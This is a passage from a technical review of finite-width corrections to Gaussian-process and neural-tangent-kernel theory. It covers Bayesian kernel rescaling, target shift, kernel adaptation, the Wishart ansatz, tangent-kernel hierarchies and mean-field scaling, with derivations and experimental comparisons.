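This equation is exact. In 2023, Pacelli, Ariosto and colleagues proposed treating $A_t$ as Gaussian with its true variance $t^{\mathsf T}Kt$. The right-hand side then becomes $(1+t^{\mathsf T}Kt/N)^{-N/2}$, which is the exact result for a linear network, but with the nonlinear network's kernel as $K$. Helias and colleagues explain that this amounts to treating the activations as jointly Gaussian with the correct covariance. The nonlinearity then affects the result only through $K$.

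The network therefore behaves like an infinite one with kernel $sK$, where $s$ has the same prior as in the linear case. With $\Gamma_s=sK+\sigma^2I$, the peak satisfies

$$N\Big(1-\frac1s\Big)=y^{\mathsf T}\Gamma_s^{-1}K\,\Gamma_s^{-1}y-\operatorname{tr}\big(K\Gamma_s^{-1}\big).$$

Setting $s=1$ on the right-hand side recovers the first-order estimate. Solving the full equation takes little more computation. Diagonalising $K$ once turns the right-hand side into a sum over eigenvalues, and a standard root-finder can then solve for $s$. The infinite-width formulas, with $sK$ in place of $K$, then give the predictions.

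The earlier power-law example shows the difference. There the kernel's eigenvalues fall as $k^{-2}$, the labels contain noise of variance 1, and the target has $r=4$ times the variance that the prior expects. The equation reduces to

$$(s-1)\sqrt s=\frac{\pi\sqrt P}{4N}\,(r-s).$$

With 1,000 units and 10,000 examples, the solution is $s=1.20$, close to the first-order value of 1.23. With a million examples it is 2.06, while first-order theory gives about 3.4.

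The Gaussian step relies on the central limit theorem, so the terms of $A_t$ for different examples must be only weakly correlated. Helias and colleagues also warn that a calculation at the peak ignores kernel fluctuations, which in some settings noticeably change the statistics of the predictions.

### Shifting the target

*A self consistent theory of Gaussian Processes captures feature learning effects*, by Naveh and Ringel, keeps the kernel fixed and changes the labels instead. Let $\delta_\mu=(y_\mu-\bar f(x_\mu))/\sigma^2$ be the finite network's residual at example $\mu$, divided by the noise level. At infinite width, $\Gamma\delta=y$. At finite width the equations become

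$$\Gamma\delta=y-\Delta,\qquad \Delta_\nu=\sum_{n=4,6,\dots}\frac1{(n-1)!}\sum_{\mu_1,\dots,\mu_{n-1}}\kappa_n(f_\nu,f_{\mu_1},\dots,f_{\mu_{n-1}})\,\delta_{\mu_1}\cdots\delta_{\mu_{n-1}},$$

where $\kappa_n$ is the $n$-th joint cumulant of the untrained network's outputs. The prediction at a test input is $k_*^{\mathsf T}\delta+\Delta_*$. To solve the equations, start from $\Delta=0$, compute $\delta$, use it to update $\Delta$, and repeat until the values settle. With only the fourth cumulant, the first pass reproduces the cubic term of the first-order correction. The linear term never appears, because it comes from fluctuations around the peak.

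Approximating by the peak normally requires the exponent to be a large number times a function of a few variables. Naveh and Ringel acknowledge that they cannot write their exponent in this form, but they argue that the approximation still works for large datasets, provided that the sums over examples reflect the whole dataset and not a few dominant points. As a preliminary check, they trained a convolutional network on 16 to 64 natural images. Its outputs on the training set showed no measurable departure from Gaussian fluctuations, even when its predictions were far from the infinite-width ones.

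The main example is a linear convolutional network with $N$ channels. It splits an input with $d$ coordinates into non-overlapping patches, and each channel applies its own filter to all of them. Each pair of patch and channel has its own readout weight. The target comes from a network of the same kind with one channel. Sharing filters across patches does not affect the infinite-width kernel, so the kernel is $x\cdot x'/d$, as for a fully connected linear network. The infinite network therefore needs a number of examples proportional to $d$ to learn the target.

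For large datasets the equations reduce to a single one for $\varepsilon$, the fraction of the target that the network misses. Leaving out a fitted correction for the randomness of the dataset, one can rewrite it as

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\sigma^2/P}{\lambda+\sigma^2/P},\qquad \lambda=\frac1d\left[1-\frac1{Nd}\Big(\frac{\varepsilon P}{\sigma^2}\Big)^2\right]^{-1}.$$

The first formula is the infinite-width result for a component with eigenvalue $\lambda$. Training raises this eigenvalue along the target above its initial value of $1/d$, but does not raise the kernel as a whole. Since the bracket must stay positive, $\varepsilon$ is below $\sigma^2\sqrt{Nd}/P$. The required number of examples therefore grows as $\sqrt{Nd}$ instead of $d$.

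For $d=900$, $P=2{,}000$ and $\sigma^2=10$, the equation gives the following values:

| Channels $N$ | Share of target missed, self-consistent | Share missed, first order |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 82% | 82% |
| 100 | 77% | 77% |
| 24 | 60% | 63% |
| 4 | 29% | −29% |

Naveh and Ringel found the same pattern in trained networks. Across datasets of 62 to 650 examples, their theory became more accurate as the dataset grew. On the two smaller datasets, first-order theory was accurate for 24 or more channels and quickly failed below that. Solving the self-consistent equation with only the fourth cumulant avoided impossible values but was still inaccurate below about 25 channels. This inaccuracy limits the method in practice, because the higher cumulants of most nonlinear networks are unknown.

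The theory also predicts when the target's filter can be detected in a single trained network. Below a critical number of channels, 473 in one example, the covariance matrix of the learned filters has an eigenvalue outside the range for random filters.

Naveh and Ringel apply the method to one nonlinear network, which is fully connected with quadratic activations. The target depends on the square of a single projection of the input. As the noise vanishes, the finite network needs about $2d$ examples to learn it, while the infinite-width limit needs on the order of $d^2$. Solving the target-shift equations numerically gives the correct threshold of $2d$.

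### Adapting the whole kernel

A third method makes every entry of the hidden layer's kernel an unknown. Seroussi, Naveh and Ringel pioneered it, and Helias and colleagues present a version due to Fischer and colleagues. Let $C$ be the kernel matrix at the peak, and let $N\,R(C)$ be the cost of moving it away from $K$, as in the integral over kernels. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives

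$$\frac12\Big[\delta\delta^{\mathsf T}-(C+\sigma^2I)^{-1}\Big]=N\,\frac{\partial R}{\partial C},\qquad \delta=(C+\sigma^2I)^{-1}y.$$

For a linear network the derivative of $R$ is $\frac12(K^{-1}-C^{-1})$. For other activations, Helias and colleagues approximate $R$ by a quadratic function around $K$. The equation then becomes

$$C_{\mu\nu}=K_{\mu\nu}+\frac1{2N}\sum_{\rho,\lambda}\operatorname{Cov}(\phi_\mu\phi_\nu,\phi_\rho\phi_\lambda)\Big[\delta_\rho\delta_\lambda-(C+\sigma^2I)^{-1}_{\rho\lambda}\Big].$$

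This is the first-order formula for the hidden kernel, with the adapted kernel $C$ in place of $K$ on the right-hand side. The covariance has $P^4$ entries, but they don't have to be stored, because the sum equals the covariance, over random hidden units, between $\phi_\mu\phi_\nu$ and the scalar $(\delta\cdot\phi)^2-\phi^{\mathsf T}(C+\sigma^2I)^{-1}\phi$. Computing it by averaging over sampled units takes about $P^2$ operations per unit in each iteration.

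Small changes to the kernel's entries again add up. For labels of $\pm1$, a term $yy^{\mathsf T}/N$ changes each entry by only $1/N$ in magnitude, but it has an eigenvalue of $P/N$. At fixed load, one direction of the adapted kernel can therefore clearly stand out from the rest.

In a network with several hidden layers, each layer has its own $P\times P$ matrix, and the equations for all layers are coupled. Baglioni and colleagues object that, when $P$ is comparable to $N$, solving these equations is not fundamentally simpler than sampling the $N\times N$ weight matrices directly. They note that earlier work of this kind covered two to four hidden layers.

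The linear network with one hidden layer shows what else these calculations leave out. Summing all cumulants in the target-shift equations gives the mean prediction of a kernel $sK$, with

$$N\Big(1-\frac1s\Big)=\delta^{\mathsf T}K\delta.$$

For large $N$, kernel adaptation leads to the same mean prediction. The equation for rescaling also subtracts the trace $\operatorname{tr}(K\Gamma_s^{-1})$, which roughly counts the learned modes. The trace comes from fluctuations around the peak. Rescaling includes them because it integrates over everything except $s$. The other two methods fix $P$ or more variables at their peak values, and although each neglected fluctuation is small, together they contribute a term of order $P$. For a load of 0.5 and vanishing label noise, the scales are:

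| Target-to-prior ratio $r$ | Correct scale | Target shift or kernel adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.37 |
| 4 | 1.69 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 7.33 | 7.59 |

Helias and colleagues find the same problem by comparing the exact probability density of a linear network's hidden kernel with the approximation $e^{-NR(C)}$. The two agree only if $P\ll N$ or if the inputs have far fewer than $N$ coordinates. In the second case the network has few modes to learn, so the trace is small compared with $N$.

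The missing term has little effect when the labels are much larger than typical outputs under the prior. Every ordinary task meets this condition under mean-field scaling, because the initial output shrinks as the width grows. Target shift and kernel adaptation are therefore safer under mean-field scaling than under standard scaling with typical labels.

### Deep nonlinear networks

*Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (Ariosto, 2024) derives a closed formula for the test error of a network with one hidden layer at fixed load, but only an approximate expression for the probability of the labels in deeper networks. Baglioni and colleagues (2026) propose a simple approximation for deep networks, the equivalent Wishart ansatz. A Wishart matrix is a sum of outer products of independent Gaussian vectors with themselves. Given the previous layer's kernel, each layer's random kernel has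 exactly this form in a deep linear network, but not in a nonlinear one.

Let $\Theta$ be the map that turns one layer's kernel into the next layer's at infinite width. The ansatz takes the random kernel $\hat K_\ell$ of layer $\ell$, passes it through $\Theta$ once for each remaining hidden layer, and treats the result as a Wishart matrix with the correct mean. Along any fixed direction $t$, a Wishart matrix is its mean times the same random factor as in the linear network, so one can remove the layers one at a time, starting from the last:

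$$t^{\mathsf T}\hat K_L\,t=s_L\,t^{\mathsf T}\Theta(\hat K_{L-1})\,t=s_Ls_{L-1}\,t^{\mathsf T}\Theta^2(\hat K_{L-2})\,t=\dots=s_L\cdots s_1\;t^{\mathsf T}K\,t.$$

Here $K$ is the infinite-width kernel of the whole network, and the factors $s_\ell$ are independent. A fully connected network with one output thus needs only one number per layer. If all layers have the same width, the peak is again at $s=u^L$, as in deep linear networks, and

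$$N(u-1)=s\Big[y^{\mathsf T}\Gamma_s^{-1}K\,\Gamma_s^{-1}y-\operatorname{tr}\big(K\Gamma_s^{-1}\big)\Big].$$

For $L=1$ this is the rescaling equation for one hidden layer. For ReLU networks it matches Li and Sompolinsky's approximation.

The ansatz cannot hold in every direction, because if $t$ selects a single input, the kernel of a ReLU layer has a relative variance of $5/N$, not the $2/N$ that the ansatz assumes. Baglioni and colleagues measured the distribution of the overall scale in random networks at a load of 1. With three and five hidden layers, error-function networks were close to the prediction, although very large scales were slightly rarer. In ReLU networks, large and small scales were more common than the ansatz predicts.

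To test predictions after training, they sampled the posterior of networks with up to about ten hidden layers. One set of experiments used 200 units per layer and the error-function activation to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones in the MNIST dataset. They measured the fit by

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum(\text{relative error of the ansatz})^2}{\sum(\text{relative error of the infinite-width theory})^2},$$

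summed over depths and dataset sizes. On MNIST, $R^2$ was 0.993 for the training loss and 0.999 for the test error. On photographs of cars and planes from the CIFAR-10 dataset, it was 0.982 and 0.955. Averaged over these two datasets and one with Gaussian inputs, the values for the test error were 0.953 for error-function networks and 0.970 for ReLU.

These are good results for a theory with so few unknowns, but $R^2$ makes them look slightly better than they are because it squares the errors. An $R^2$ of 0.953 means that the typical error is still 22% of the infinite-width theory's error. For the MNIST test error, this ratio is 3%.

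In some ReLU experiments, the finite-width error curve crossed the infinite-width curve as depth increased. This crossing is weaker evidence of effects beyond first-order theory than the size of the deviations is. Baglioni and colleagues take it as proof of such effects, arguing that a correction proportional to $LP/N$ could never change sign, but that holds only if the coefficient is constant. In a nonlinear network the kernel changes with depth, so the coefficient can change sign.

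The ansatz failed systematically in two ways, both at 2.5 examples per unit. In the first, its predictions gradually drifted away from the sampled values when the inputs were Gaussian and the network had more than about three hidden layers, although the test error for error-function networks was never off by more than 5 to 8%. At the same ratio of examples to units, the ansatz remained accurate for one hidden layer. It also remained accurate on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at the depths tested for this drift.

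The other failure is an abrupt drop in error. In ReLU networks trained on cars and planes with little label noise, training and test errors suddenly became much lower at six or more hidden layers, while the ansatz predicted a smooth curve. The drop became sharper as $N$ and $P$ increased together, so it is not an effect of small networks. Four different sampling algorithms produced the same drop. In each run, the errors matched the ansatz over a long plateau, then dropped to a lower level and stayed there. With some algorithms the plateau lasted for millions of updates, so a shorter run would have seemed to confirm the ansatz. Baglioni and colleagues know of no mechanism that explains the drop.

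Convolutional networks need more than one number per layer. For one convolutional layer with $p$ patches and no pooling, the effective kernel is

$$K_{\text{eff}}(x,x')=\frac1p\sum_{i,j=1}^{p}q_{ij}\,K_{ij}(x,x'),$$

where $K_{ij}$ compares patch $i$ of one image with patch $j$ of the other. At infinite width $q$ is the identity matrix, so the network compares only patches at the same position. At finite width, training can change the weight of each position and introduce comparisons between different positions. In deeper networks the matrix covers pairs of paths through the layers.

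This changes the mean prediction even without label noise, whereas a single scale factor would cancel out of it. Baglioni and colleagues confirmed this on images of pullovers and coats, where the theory reproduced much of the shift in the mean prediction for individual images. In a ten-class experiment, the theory reproduced the trends in accuracy but overestimated many of the individual shifts.

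### A new scale or a new shape

Researchers disagree about what these results imply for learning at finite width. Baglioni and colleagues argue that in fully connected networks with $P$ comparable to $N$, most of the difference from infinite width is an overall rescaling of the kernel. Researchers who study kernel adaptation emphasise changes in the kernel's shape, which let a network learn some targets from far fewer examples.

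Part of the disagreement arises because "kernel" can mean either the hidden layer's kernel or the effective kernel of the outputs. Baglioni and colleagues trained ReLU networks with four hidden layers on 1,000 images of cars and planes, using mean-field scaling. The last hidden layer's kernel developed a strong block pattern that separated the two classes. Yet the infinite-width kernel, multiplied by 0.119 and otherwise unchanged, predicted the test error well. Mean-field scaling gave a substantially lower error than standard scaling, almost entirely because it reduced the variance of the predictions. Rescaling the infinite-width kernel can therefore still work when the hidden layer's kernel has visibly changed.

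A stronger argument for a change of shape, based on what the network can predict, is that the Gaussian assumption behind rescaling can fail. Ringel and colleagues examine this assumption, which requires the sum $\sum_\mu\delta_\mu\phi(w\cdot x_\mu)$ to be Gaussian across random units. If the residuals $\delta_\mu$ are mostly a linear function of the inputs, the sum is nearly linear in $w$ and therefore Gaussian. But with enough data, the network learns the linear part of the target, leaving only the rest in the residuals. If the rest is quadratic in one projection $w_0\cdot x$, the sum contains $(w_0\cdot w)^2$, which is far from Gaussian. (For odd activations such as the error function, the quadratic contribution vanishes and the cubic one takes its place.) The few units whose weights point along $w_0$ then fit the residuals much better than the Gaussian assumption allows.

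This greatly affects how much data the network needs. For inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, the kernel's eigenvalues for polynomials of degree $\ell$ are of order $d^{-\ell}$. Regression with such a kernel needs about $d^\ell$ examples to learn the degree-$\ell$ part of the target, and rescaling the kernel does not change this power. Ringel and colleagues cite several studies in which finite networks with mean-field scaling learned quadratic and cubic components from a number of examples proportional to $d$. For a quadratic component in 1,000 dimensions, such a network would need thousands of examples, while kernel regression would need about a million.

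The experiments that support rescaling mostly do not cover this situation. They used about a thousand training examples, and the targets for the Gaussian inputs were linear. Baglioni and colleagues say that other tasks may change the mean prediction more. The sudden drop in error on cars and planes may be one such case, since the network performs much better than any theory based on a single scale predicts.

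For a fully connected network with standard scaling and $P$ comparable to $N$, rescaling the kernel is the sensible first calculation. It takes little more work than the infinite-width prediction and removes most of the error in the published tests. It is least reliable for targets that depend nonlinearly on a few directions in the input, especially when $P$ is well above $d$ and label noise is low. Baglioni and colleagues point out that claims of a change in the kernel's shape should use the rescaled kernel as the baseline, because a large gap from the infinite-width prediction may be due to scale alone.

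### As many examples as weights

All three methods keep $P/N$, the number of training examples per unit, fixed. A network with $d$ input coordinates and one hidden layer of $N$ units has about $Nd$ hidden weights, which grows as $N^2$ if $d$ grows in proportion to $N$. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, the network has a million hidden weights, so 10,000 examples amount to ten per unit but only one per hundred weights.

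Once $P$ also grows as $N^2$, the data can in principle determine the weights of individual units. A rescaled kernel cannot represent this effect. Its scale approaches the value that best fits the labels, and after that it behaves like any fixed kernel. With about $d^2$ examples it can learn the quadratic part of a generic target but not the higher-degree parts, whereas a network that recovers the target's units learns all the parts together. Baglioni and colleagues suggest that changes in a fully connected network's kernel that take many numbers to describe may appear only when $P$ grows as $N^2$. They add that this regime may be a better model for training on extreme amounts of data, as in language-model pre-training.

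Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation*, analyse this case for a network with one hidden layer whose width is proportional to the input dimension. A teacher network with the same architecture generates the labels, and the learner knows the distribution of the teacher's weights. They calculate the best performance any learner could achieve. Feature learning emerges when the number of examples is comparable to the number of weights, and the learner passes through several transitions as the dataset grows.

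*Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) studies a related problem in which the learner already knows the teacher's readout weights. It defines the teacher's effective width as the number of hidden units the learner has at least partly recovered. This number depends on the amount of data, and recovery begins with a jump at a threshold instead of growing smoothly from zero. The few rigorous results in this regime cover simpler settings.

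These calculations assume random teachers with a known architecture, so they do not yet provide an equation to solve for a given kernel matrix and labels. For real data, Baglioni and colleagues say the regimes where $P$ grows faster than $N$ are unexplored, and they expect them to be extremely difficult to analyse.

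## Networks trained by gradient descent, and the scale of the output

The corrections described so far apply to Bayesian learning. In gradient descent without added noise or weight decay, nothing removes the weights' dependence on their initial values. The trained network is a deterministic function of the data and the initial weights, so the random initialization is the only source of randomness in its predictions.

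### The tangent kernel

Let $\theta$ be the vector of all the weights, and let training follow the gradient of the total squared error $\frac12\sum_\mu(f(x_\mu)-y_\mu)^2$ in continuous time. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt}=-\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}\Theta(x,x_\mu)\big(f(x_\mu)-y_\mu\big),\qquad \Theta(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x').$$

$\Theta$ is the neural tangent kernel. As $N$ grows at fixed $P$, it tends to a deterministic function that stays constant during training. The outputs on the training set then approach the labels exponentially:

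$$f(t)=y+e^{-t\Theta}\big(f(0)-y\big).$$

The final prediction, averaged over initial weights, is the noise-free Gaussian-process mean with $\Theta$ in place of $K$. The spread around this mean is generally not a posterior variance, because the initial outputs have covariance $K$ but training changes them through $\Theta$.

Finite width changes $\Theta$ in two ways. Its entries fluctuate by order $1/\sqrt N$ at initialisation, and they then move during training, typically by order $1/N$. A linear network with one hidden layer shows both effects. Write it as $f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{Nd}}\sum_ia_i\,w_i\cdot x$, with standard Gaussian initial weights. The prior is the same as before, but moving the scale factors out of the weights changes how fast each layer learns. For a single training input with $|x|^2=d$, let $h$ be the vector of hidden activations $w_i\cdot x/\sqrt d$. Then

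$$f=\frac{a\cdot h}{\sqrt N},\qquad \Theta=\frac{|a|^2+|h|^2}{N}.$$

Training multiplies $a+h$ by some factor and divides $a-h$ by the same factor, so the product of their lengths stays constant. This gives an exact relation:

$$\Theta(t)^2-\frac{4f(t)^2}{N}=\Theta(0)^2-\frac{4f(0)^2}{N}.$$

Since $\Theta(0)$ is close to 2, training changes the kernel by about $(y^2-f(0)^2)/N$. With 1,000 units, the initial kernel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.06, and training on a label of 2 typically changes it by 0.003.

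The movement grows with the dataset because all the examples act on the same readout weights. For $P$ perpendicular inputs of this length, the change in the kernel matrix is, to first order,

$$\frac{1}{2N}\Big[yy^{\mathsf T}-f(0)f(0)^{\mathsf T}+\big(|y|^2-|f(0)|^2\big)I\Big].$$

The term proportional to $I$ averages to $\frac{P}{2N}(r-1)I$ over the initial weights. Both this shift in the kernel scale and the change along $yy^{\mathsf T}$ are half what Bayesian learning produces for the same labels. The load $P/N$ therefore matters for gradient descent too, at least in this network. The effect of the random initial weights also grows with the number of examples. At one example per ten units, the eigenvalues of the initial kernel matrix range from about 1.5 to 2.7 instead of all being 2, so the network fits some combinations of labels almost twice as fast as others.

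### Corrections and training time

Dyer and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams*, computed the movement for deep nonlinear networks from a chain of equations. Let $O_1=f$ and $O_2=\Theta$, and let each further $O_{s+1}$ be the inner product of the gradient of $O_s$ with the gradient of $f$ at one more input. Then

$$\frac{dO_s}{dt}=-\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}O_{s+1}(\dots,x_\mu)\big(f(x_\mu)-y_\mu\big).$$

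$O_3$ and $O_4$ are of order $1/N$, while $O_5$ affects the result only at order $1/N^2$. Dropping $O_5$ and everything after it closes the chain. With the infinite-width residuals $\Delta_\mu(t)=f(x_\mu)-y_\mu$, the change in the kernel is

$$\Theta_1(t)=-\int_0^t\!dt'\sum_\mu O_3(x_\mu)\,\Delta_\mu(t')+\int_0^t\!dt'\!\int_0^{t'}\!dt''\sum_{\mu,\nu}O_4(x_\mu,x_\nu)\,\Delta_\nu(t'')\,\Delta_\mu(t'),$$

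where $O_3$ and $O_4$ take their initial values and also depend on the two inputs at which one evaluates $\Theta$. Substituting $\Theta+\Theta_1$ into the equation for $f$ gives the correction to the output. The sums have $P$ and $P^2$ terms, and the time integrals bring in inverse eigenvalues of $\Theta$. For perpendicular inputs, most entries of $O_4$ are zero on average, which is why the movement above grew only as $P$.

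The powers of $N$ come from a counting rule that Dyer and Gur-Ari state as a conjecture. The rule bounds the average of a product of $m$ factors, each of them $f$ or one of its derivatives. If factors that share a derivative index are grouped together, giving $n_e$ groups of even size and $n_o$ of odd size, the average is at most of order $N^{n_e+n_o/2-m/2}$. The rate of change of $\Theta$ has four factors in groups of three and one, which gives a bound of order $1/N$. Dyer and Gur-Ari proved the rule for linear networks, for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation, and for ReLU networks when all the inputs are equal. In networks with three hidden layers and widths from 128 to 8,192, the rule held in every case they tested, although some averages fell faster than it requires. The rule applies at a fixed training time as $N$ grows, so it does not cover training times that increase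 with the size of the dataset.

Huang and Yau (2019), in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*, independently found the same chain and proved bounds that depend on time. If the activation is smooth and any fixed number of the inputs are linearly independent, each kernel entry changes at time $t$ at a rate of at most about $(1+t)/N$, up to logarithmic factors. The bound holds for times up to a power of $N$ slightly below $\sqrt N$. They divide the loss by $P$, so training takes about $P/\lambda$ time, where $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the initial kernel matrix.

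A rough calculation shows how the dataset enters. Over a time $P/\lambda$, each entry can move by about $(P/\lambda)^2/N$. If all the entries move together, an eigenvalue can shift by $P$ times as much. Keeping this below $\lambda$ requires

$$N\gtrsim\Big(\frac P\lambda\Big)^3,$$

which is, up to logarithms, the width at which Huang and Yau prove that the training error falls exponentially to zero. To show that a kernel frozen at its initial value describes the whole of training, they need $N$ much larger than $P^{7/2}$ when $\lambda$ is of order 1. If the kernel can move but the next quantity in the chain stays frozen, $N$ much larger than $P^3$ is enough. For 1,000 examples that means more than a billion units. These are sufficient conditions, which allow for every entry moving in the worst direction throughout training. In the linear example, the kernel barely moves as soon as $N$ is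 much larger than $P$ and the labels are of ordinary size.

A more recent theorem bounds the error in the predictions. Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan (2025), in *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes*, compare the output of a trained network at one test input, over random initialisations, with its infinite-width Gaussian distribution. For one hidden layer, the squared transport distance between the two satisfies

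$$\mathcal W_2^2\le m\left[\frac{c_1\log N}{\lambda^3Nd}+\frac{c_2\,d}{\lambda^mN^{m/4}}\,(1+t^8)\right],$$

where $\lambda$ is now the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width tangent kernel on the training set. The exponent $m$ can be any number from 5 upwards if the network is wide enough. Choosing a large $m$ makes the time-dependent term negligible even if training time grows as a power of $N$, so the squared distance falls at least as fast as $\log N/N$. The factor $t^8$ comes from rare initialisations in which the starting kernel is badly conditioned.

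The constants do not depend on $N$, $d$ or $t$, but they can depend on the training data, so the theorem does not show how wide a network must be for a given $P$. It also requires a bounded activation, which excludes ReLU. The rate can probably be improved. Before training, the squared distance falls as $1/N^2$, and Mosig García and colleagues suspect that a sharper proof would tighten their bound.

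### Why $\sqrt N$ examples can be enough

In *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022) directly measured the dataset size at which a trained network starts to do worse than its infinite-width limit. They drew inputs from a sphere and used a polynomial of one projection of the input as the target. For each setting, they trained 400 ReLU networks, one for each pairing of 20 random training sets with 20 random initialisations, and compared the test error with that of regression using the infinite-width tangent kernel. They subtracted each network's initial output so that it could not contribute to the variation between initialisations. They also varied a constant that multiplies the output. A large constant gives lazy training, in which small weight changes fit the labels and the kernel hardly changes, while a small constant forces the weights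 to move further, so the network learns features.

Lazy networks always had a higher test error than infinite-width regression. Averaging the predictions of 20 networks brought the error close to the infinite-width value, so the excess came mostly from variance between initialisations. Atanasov and colleagues defined the onset of finite-width behaviour as the dataset size at which this variance makes up half the test error. This onset grew roughly as $\sqrt N$.

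This dataset is much smaller than one would expect from the load, which is only $1/\sqrt N$ at $P=\sqrt N$. The load measures how far the kernel moves, whereas the onset compares the error due to finite width with the error that would remain at infinite width. In these experiments the target is an eigenfunction of the kernel, and the infinite-width error falls very quickly, as $1/P^2$. The random kernel adds an error of order $1/N$, which more data cannot remove because a lazily trained network keeps its initial kernel. The two errors are equal when $P$ is about $\sqrt N$. For 10,000 units this happens at around 100 examples, up to a constant. Finite width has then doubled the error, but both contributions are only of order $10^{-4}$.

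The onset therefore depends on the task. If the infinite-width error falls as $P^{-\beta}$, Atanasov and colleagues expect the onset at $P\sim N^{1/\beta}$, which is proportional to $N$ for $\beta=1$ and to $N^2$ for $\beta=\frac12$. This assumes the added error stays at order $1/N$ as the dataset grows. If the added error increases with the number of learned modes, as the kernel shift does in Bayesian networks, the onset comes earlier.

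With feature learning, the test error kept falling up to larger dataset sizes and levelled off at a lower value. A trained network's test error closely matched that of regression with its own final tangent kernel, so changes in that kernel can account for the improvement. Training strengthens the kernel along the target, which makes its random part relatively less important. Over an intermediate range of dataset sizes, networks that learned features did better than the infinite-width tangent kernel, but with enough data they too did worse.

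### A different infinite-width limit

Shrinking the output with width makes feature learning survive at infinite width. Divide the output of the Bayesian linear network by $\sqrt N$, which is mean-field scaling. The prior covariance of the outputs falls from $K$ to $K/N$, so the target-to-prior ratio rises from $r$ to $Nr$. In the quadratic equation for the kernel scale, the load multiplies this ratio, and the factors of $N$ cancel:

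$$s^2-\Big(1-\frac PN\Big)s-Pr=0.$$

As $N\to\infty$ at fixed $P$, the solution tends to

$$s=\frac{1+\sqrt{1+4Pr}}{2},$$

where $r$ is still the ratio under standard scaling. The scale stays away from 1 at any width. The hidden layer also keeps learning, since its average kernel tends to $K+yy^{\mathsf T}/s$ instead of $K$. Take two inputs with similarity 0.75 and noise-free labels $+1$ and $-1$. Then $Pr=8$ and $s=3.37$, and the cosine of the angle between the two hidden representations falls from 0.75 to about 0.35. Under standard scaling, it would stay at 0.75 in the limit. (With label noise, the assumed $\sigma^2$ must shrink as $1/N$ too. Otherwise the prior, which now concentrates at zero, prevents the network from fitting the labels.)

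Gradient descent has the same kind of limit. In the one-example network above, replacing $f$ by $\sqrt N f$ cancels the $1/N$ in the exact relation. After a matching increase in the learning rate, the kernel follows

$$\Theta=2\sqrt{1+f^2}$$

at infinite width, and it grows from 2 to 2.83 as the network fits a label of 1.

Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2024), in *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks*, compared the two scalings on CIFAR-10 images by widening a 64-channel convolutional network according to each. As the network grew, the test loss got worse under the standard scaling but improved under the mean-field one. For deep networks, researchers usually call the mean-field scaling the maximal update parametrisation, or μP. It specifies how the initial weights and learning rates should change with width so that every hidden layer keeps learning at the same pace.

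### Fluctuations around the feature-learning limit

Mean-field networks of finite width have corrections too, but around a limit that already includes feature learning. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, collect the outputs and the kernels of all layers, at all training times, into one long vector $q$. Over random initialisations, its probability density is proportional to $e^{NS(q)}$ for a function $S$ that does not depend on $N$. The peak is the infinite-width solution. Near the peak the distribution is approximately Gaussian, with covariance

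$$\frac1N\,D^{-1}\kappa\,(D^{-1})^{\mathsf T}.$$

The matrix $\kappa$ describes the noise from averaging over $N$ units, and $D$ describes how a disturbance in one quantity affects the others. For example, an error in an early kernel changes the outputs and then later kernels. The expansion is in $1/N$ only, so it allows feature learning of any strength. Bordelon and Pehlevan derive the result at a physics level of rigour.

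The equations are solvable for a linear network with one hidden layer and perpendicular inputs. At infinite width, the residuals always point along the label vector $y$. At finite width, they also fluctuate in the $P-1$ directions perpendicular to $y$, each with variance of order $1/N$. If the length of $y$ stays fixed, the total variance is of order $P/N$, while the correction to the mean is only of order $1/N$. The first-order formula for the training error broke down as $P$ approached $N$. Mean-field scaling therefore doesn't remove the dependence on the dataset, although stronger feature learning did reduce the variance.

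When each training step uses new examples, the variance is of order $d/N$. The number of directions in the data, $d$, replaces the number of examples, just as the number of learned modes replaced $P$ in the Bayesian estimate.

The full equations are too large to solve for most networks, because with $T$ training steps and $P$ examples the matrices have of order $T^4P^4$ entries. For 100 steps and 100 examples, that is $10^{16}$. For a six-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, Bordelon and Pehlevan instead averaged the outputs of eight networks at each width and measured how fast the averaged training loss fell. Wider networks learned faster even after this averaging, so finite width had changed the mean as well as adding variance. The rate constant they fitted was linear in $1/N$ for wide networks, but a quadratic term became visible at about 100 channels. On a smaller subset of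 the images, the linear term was enough, which suggests that more data makes the higher-order terms matter at larger widths.

### Agreement across realistic widths

*Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) reports experiments at a much larger scale. Early in training, wide mean-field networks of different widths had the same loss curves and nearly the same output on individual test inputs. On CIFAR-5M, a dataset of millions of images similar to CIFAR-10, the agreement lasted throughout training. The hidden representations also agreed. On ImageNet, a harder image-classification task, and in language modelling, the networks increasingly differed as training went on.

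With millions of images and, say, 1,000 channels, the load is in the thousands. Does the agreement contradict a rule based on $P/N$? It would if the rule measured the distance from every infinite-width limit, but we derived it as a distance from the limit with a fixed kernel. The linear Bayesian network shows how different the two distances can be. For $N=1000$, $P=100$ and $r=4$, the fixed-kernel limit under standard scaling predicts $s=1$, and the correct value is 1.23. Under mean-field scaling, the limit is 20.51 and the correct value is 20.46. Even at $P=N$ the mean-field limit is off by only 0.8%, because the relative error is about

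$$\frac{P}{N(2s-1)}$$

and $s$ is large. This covers only the kernel scale, and Bordelon and Pehlevan's example shows that other quantities can still depart from the mean-field limit when $P$ is close to $N$.

The load also overstates the number of directions that a network learns from natural images. If that number matters more than $P$, networks should agree best on simple tasks and early in training, before they have learned many finer details. The experiments show this pattern, but nobody has counted the directions these networks learned, so the explanation remains a plausible guess.

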